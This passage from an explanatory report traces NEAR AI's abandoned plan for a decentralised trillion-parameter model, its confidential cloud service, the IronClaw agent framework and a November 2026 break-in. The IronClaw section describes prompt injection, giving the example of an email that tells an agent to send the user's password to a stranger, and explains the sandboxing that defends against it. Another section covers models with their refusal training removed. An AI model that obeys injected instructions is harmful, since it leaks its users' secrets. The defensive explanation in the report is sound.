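| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| NEAR AI's planned model | – | 1,400 billion | 28 trillion (assumed) | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

Covenant-72B is the best evidence that something like the lab's plan could work. Anyone with the right hardware could join, and a rival blockchain, Bittensor, coordinated the run and rewarded the participants. A program kept them honest without needing a TEE, by testing whether each update improved the model and whether it helped more on the participant's assigned text than on other text. The finished model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text.

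But NEAR AI's model would have needed 500 times as much computing as Covenant-72B. An average of 17 participants contributed to each Covenant-72B update, and at their combined speed the larger model would have taken about a century. (Epoch AI gives a speed for the same network that would cut this to eight years, but the timings that Lidin and colleagues report imply about a tenth of that speed.) Each participant also had to hold the whole model, which took at least eight B200 GPUs even though Covenant-72B was 19 times smaller than the model NEAR AI planned. The other approach is to split the model among many machines. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributors, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained Pluralis-8B this way in 40 days. This lets ordinary people's computers take part, but so far only in training a model with less than a hundredth of the parameters NEAR AI planned.

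Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training a frontier model over the internet is probably technically feasible, but that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. The largest decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year. If that growth continued from Covenant-72B, a run would reach the size of the one NEAR AI planned in about two years, but the leading companies would have moved on to larger runs by then. A token that pays people for computing power is one plausible way to sustain such growth. The largest volunteer computing project so far, the protein simulation folding@home, would have needed three years at its peak speed to train NEAR AI's planned model.

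Success would also have made AI harder to regulate. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large data centres are useful to governments because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. A training run on tens of thousands of the most advanced chips would still be hard to hide, but if the chips were in many countries and no company was in charge, governments might struggle to find anyone who could stop it.

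### Would the model have been open source?

In an essay NEAR (2024) published that June, Polosukhin defined open source as software whose code "is open for others to read and use". He argued that a model's training data must be open too. By this standard, the planned model would have been more open than Llama, whose training data Meta does not release. Fortune (2025) noted that many people deny that Llama is open source in the strict sense.

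Besides readable code and data, the usual definition requires that people be free to use the software for any purpose, study it, change it and share it, without paying for permission. Users of the planned model could have shared the encrypted file and studied how the lab made the model, but they would have had to pay to use it, could not have examined its weights, and could have changed it only in ways the approved software allowed.

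Polosukhin later used "open source" and "closed" in their ordinary senses. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a developer can either open-source a model and make "zero money" or keep it closed, and that the owner of a closed model would encrypt it before uploading it. In June 2024 the lab had promised to release its models as open source. Five months later it planned instead to publish its method for building the model and charge for the model itself, which may well have been the only way to pay for one of that size.

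## What became of the lab and its plans?

By December 2026 NEAR AI was selling private access to AI models, most of them trained by other companies, and giving away software for running AI agents. There is no public record of the 1.4-trillion-parameter model, or of a winner in any of the contests that were meant to lead up to it. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a break-in that may have exposed requests the company had promised to keep private.

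### The projects of 2024

The first contest had opened by January 2025, when NEAR AI's blog consisted of two posts, one announcing that the contest was live and the other offering early access to the assistant. Polosukhin had promised a public benchmark, so even one completed round should have produced a public ranking. No record of results, winners or later rounds has been found. The programme probably stopped early, though the Hub may have published results on a page that no longer exists.

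The plan for a giant model faded more slowly. *Decentralized Confidential Machine Learning*, a March 2025 NEAR AI post about a new research paper, listed joint training among the uses for TEEs. Participants would pool money, train a model and share the profits. The post did not mention the contests or the 1.4 trillion figure. The idea was still under discussion when The Cognitive Revolution released its first interview with Polosukhin on 13 September 2025. In the introduction, Labenz put the resources needed at $100 million and said it remained to be seen whether a community could produce a trillion-parameter model as good as the leading ones.

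Ten months after the launch in Bangkok, the founders' scheme for funding the model was still a plan. None of the twelve headlines on NEAR AI's blog from March 2025 to April 2026 is about a contest result or a token sale to pay for a model. In mid-2026 NEAR AI still listed training on scattered hardware as part of its research, but called it a "technical vision". That July, its research collection on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, held three sets of test data, no models, and one paper about proving that a decentralised system answered a request in time.

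The assistant was one of several agent projects. NEAR AI, whose stated goal was "open source and user-owned AGI", also built a toolkit for making and publishing agents. In May 2025 its developer page, *Build powerful, user-owned AI agents*, offered free hosting to anyone who published an agent there. Running agents privately in a TEE and earning money from them were both "coming soon", so the service still lacked the two features that would have set it apart from ordinary hosting. By June 2026 NEAR AI had archived the toolkit's code on GitHub and marked it as deprecated.

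AI Developer is the hardest project to trace. It is not among the products NEAR AI now advertises or the six most popular of its 71 code repositories, though one of the others may contain part of it. Other companies have meanwhile built tools that do much of what it was meant to do. In November 2026 NEAR AI introduced Gateway, a Mac app that connects existing coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to the models on its own service.

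### Large open models, paid for by others

While NEAR AI was looking for a way to fund its model, Chinese companies built open models of similar size. In July 2025, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download. It is a mixture of experts that uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about an eightieth of the estimate for NEAR AI's model, assuming that model used all its parameters for each token. Moonshot's investors, including the e-commerce group Alibaba, paid for the work.

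The Next Web's *MiniMax is building China’s biggest AI model yet* (2026), citing The Information, reports that MiniMax planned an open model with 2.7 trillion parameters and hoped to release it as early as the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly twice the size of the model NEAR AI had planned. MiniMax is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so its shareholders bear the cost.

These companies removed much of the reason for NEAR AI's model, which would now have to compete with free ones of similar size. Polosukhin's worry about relying on other people's subsidies is still partly justified. MiniMax gives its model away to stand out among its rivals, and that commercial motive may not last. The Next Web also reported that the Chinese government was considering limits on who abroad could use the country's best models.

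Investors were willing to put comparable sums into ventures around NEAR. In a promotional report, the blockchain analytics company Nansen describes a $120 million investment in late 2025 to launch SovereignAI. The new company planned to build confidential AI infrastructure and acquire at least 10% of all NEAR tokens. People could therefore bet on NEAR and AI before anyone had trained a model.

### From a model to a cloud service

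Private inference had been part of the plan from the start. In his November 2024 launch post, Polosukhin described a network of machines with TEEs running existing open models on people's private data, and wrote that NEAR was already developing the software. NEAR AI later published a kit for this on GitHub. During 2025, private inference went from a supporting feature to the main product.

In March 2025, Fast Company's *An AI pioneer is launching a blockchain-powered marketplace for open-source models* described a platform where other developers could sell their models under the pay-per-use scheme Polosukhin had planned for NEAR AI's own. He compared the platform to an app store. The magazine called NEAR AI a "newly formed company" and said it might soon raise money. This suggests that the lab became a separate company some time after the May 2024 announcement, though the reporter may just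 have been describing a business launch.

NEAR AI (2025) launched a simpler service, NEAR AI Cloud, on 3 December. It runs other developers' open-weight models inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). Customers send encrypted requests and can ask for a signed proof of which code ran. Software written for OpenAI's service works with it unchanged, and NEAR AI reported an extra delay of 5–10%. The Private Chat app offered the same protection to people who don't program.

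NEAR AI named three launch customers: Brave, which used the service in the test version of its browser; OpenMind, which makes an operating system for robots; and Phala, a confidential cloud provider. It said their platforms served more than 100 million users, but that figure does not show how many requests reached NEAR AI. Phala had also worked with NEAR AI on the underlying technology, so it was hardly an independent customer. Brave is better evidence of demand. By November 2026, NEAR AI was advertising that Leo, the browser's AI assistant, ran on its cloud.

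The new business made little use of the blockchain at first. At the launch, NEAR AI described its "long-term vision" as a decentralised network of machines that the blockchain would coordinate, creating demand for the NEAR token. In January 2026 it added cryptocurrency payments, and in February it announced a marketplace for GPUs with TEEs, which is closer to the original idea of people renting out their own hardware.

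Also in February, NEAR AI announced anonymous access to three closed models, ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Anonymous access gives weaker protection than a TEE, because the company that runs a closed model still has to process the text of a request, even if it doesn't know who sent it. NEAR AI now also brings business to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the kind of company Polosukhin had wanted to build an alternative to.

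In October 2026 NEAR AI introduced "abliterated" models for cybersecurity, which are models with their trained refusal of dangerous requests removed. Security teams have good reason to want them, because an ordinary model may refuse to help them look for holes in their own systems. But on 4 November NEAR AI defended its decision to open these models to every account and said that it enforces limits elsewhere. If its service is as private as it promises, its staff cannot read requests to look for misuse, so it must rely on automatic checks inside the TEE or act against accounts after someone complains. In March 2025 NEAR AI had listed the ability to add safety restrictions to a model as a benefit of its design.

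### IronClaw

NEAR AI's most popular software is IronClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents that it launched on 23 February 2026 at NEAR's conference in San Francisco. IronClaw connects a language model to tools such as messaging apps and carries out tasks for its user, some on a schedule. The developers reimplemented the ideas of OpenClaw, an earlier open-source assistant, in the programming language Rust and made security a higher priority.

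The main danger with such agents is prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains instructions that the model mistakes for its user's. For example, an email might tell the agent to send the user's Slack password to a stranger. NEAR AI's *IronClaw* documentation explains how the framework is supposed to prevent this. Each untrusted tool runs in a sealed compartment and can connect to the outside only through the main program. The main program checks that the user has approved the address, scans the request for secrets, adds the password itself, and scans the reply before passing it back. The tool never has the password and cannot reach the stranger's address. A tricked agent could still do damage through connections that the user has approved, such as by sending a message to the user's boss.

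The documentation also promises that the user's data "never leaves your control". That is reasonable for stored files and passwords, but a model has to process whatever text it works on. IronClaw uses NEAR AI's service by default and also works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose computers would then receive the text. Users who want to keep all their data under their control have to run a model on their own computer, which IronClaw allows.

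IronClaw's licences let anyone use, change and share the code, so it is fully open source, which the planned model would not have been. In June 2026 it had about 12,400 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again, while the old toolkit had 115. Stars are a poor measure of use, but a hundredfold difference suggests that IronClaw attracted much more interest. IronClaw can also write new tools for itself from a plain-language description, which makes it the closest of NEAR AI's current projects to AI Developer.

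### Who leads NEAR AI now?

In October 2025 the NEAR Foundation (2025) named George Zeng general manager of NEAR AI and chief product officer of the foundation. It presented the appointment as part of a move from building infrastructure to selling products. Polosukhin said NEAR had focused on "building great tech" since the beginning and the new executives would help turn that technology into products.

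Two months later, BetaNews' *Near AI's confidential computing platform lets companies run AI models securely* called Polosukhin "founder and CEO of Near AI". The team page on 5 December 2026 listed him only as founder. It listed Sergey Astretsov as product lead, but did not list Zeng or any chief executive or general manager. Of the six members of technical staff, five worked in engineering and one in research.

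Skidanov is not on the page either, and there is no public record of when or why his role ended. NEAR AI now describes itself as "founded by Illia Polosukhin". That may be correct if Polosukhin set up the present company alone, but it omits Skidanov, who co-founded the lab.

The mission has changed along with the people. In 2024 the founders wanted to build open-source AI that its users would own, and Polosukhin planned to work towards a shared AGI. NEAR AI's mission is now to build "verifiable, privacy-preserving AI" in which every computation is private, every result is provable and every participant is rewarded. NEAR AI still describes a user-owned future, but its mission statement mentions neither open source nor AGI. Nansen wrote that the problem NEAR AI solves is trust rather than the capability of models.

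In 2018 the start-up was paying people for data that could teach a machine to do their work. That idea has returned in a new form. Trace Commons, a recent project, lets people keep the records of what their agents did, share them selectively and perhaps earn something from them. Gateway gives users credits for data they choose to share.

### The break-in of November 2026

On 8 November 2026 an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that NEAR AI uses to run its models. The flaw let the intruder run code on one server and, from there, reach other parts of the company's infrastructure. NEAR AI published its account the next day. According to that account, the intruder obtained or could have seen:

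- the names and email addresses of about 100 users, and for some of them their plan and balance, from a system behind Private Chat
- the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents that were running outside a TEE
- the access keys of two NEAR AI Cloud customers, which were in the logs
- requests that the server was processing that day, including those in confidential mode

NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had reached stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files. It ended all active sessions, replaced its passwords and keys, took Private Chat offline and fixed the flaw on every server. It also contacted the users whose details or agents the intruder had accessed, and promised to notify regulators where the law required it. There is no independent account of the incident. NEAR AI's findings cover its investigation only "to date", so the numbers could still rise.

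Some of the damage came from products the company had already given up but left online with people's data in them. NEAR AI called Private Chat "previously deprecated" less than a year after launching it, and the 18 agents were on what it called a legacy deployment.

The exposure of confidential requests matters more, because privacy is what NEAR AI sells. When it launched the cloud service, it promised that requests would be "inaccessible even to NEAR AI or the hardware owner". That promise may have held, since it covered only those two parties. The intruder got in through the program inside the TEE, which has to decrypt requests to answer them. Polosukhin had argued that breaking into one of these chips would be extremely expensive, but the intruder did not need to break into one. The signed proof would not have alerted customers either, because the TEE was presumably running the approved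 version of SGLang, which contained the flaw.

NEAR AI acknowledged this limit, writing that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". It said it would examine that software as rigorously as the protected hardware environment, and that its code remains public for anyone to check. Public inspection helps, but SGLang's code was public too, and NEAR AI had to report the flaw to the project after the attack.

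The same flaw could have done far more damage if NEAR AI had built its giant model. The program inside the TEE also needs the decrypted weights, so the intruder might have copied them. Because the service mainly runs open-weight models, there were few secret weights to steal.
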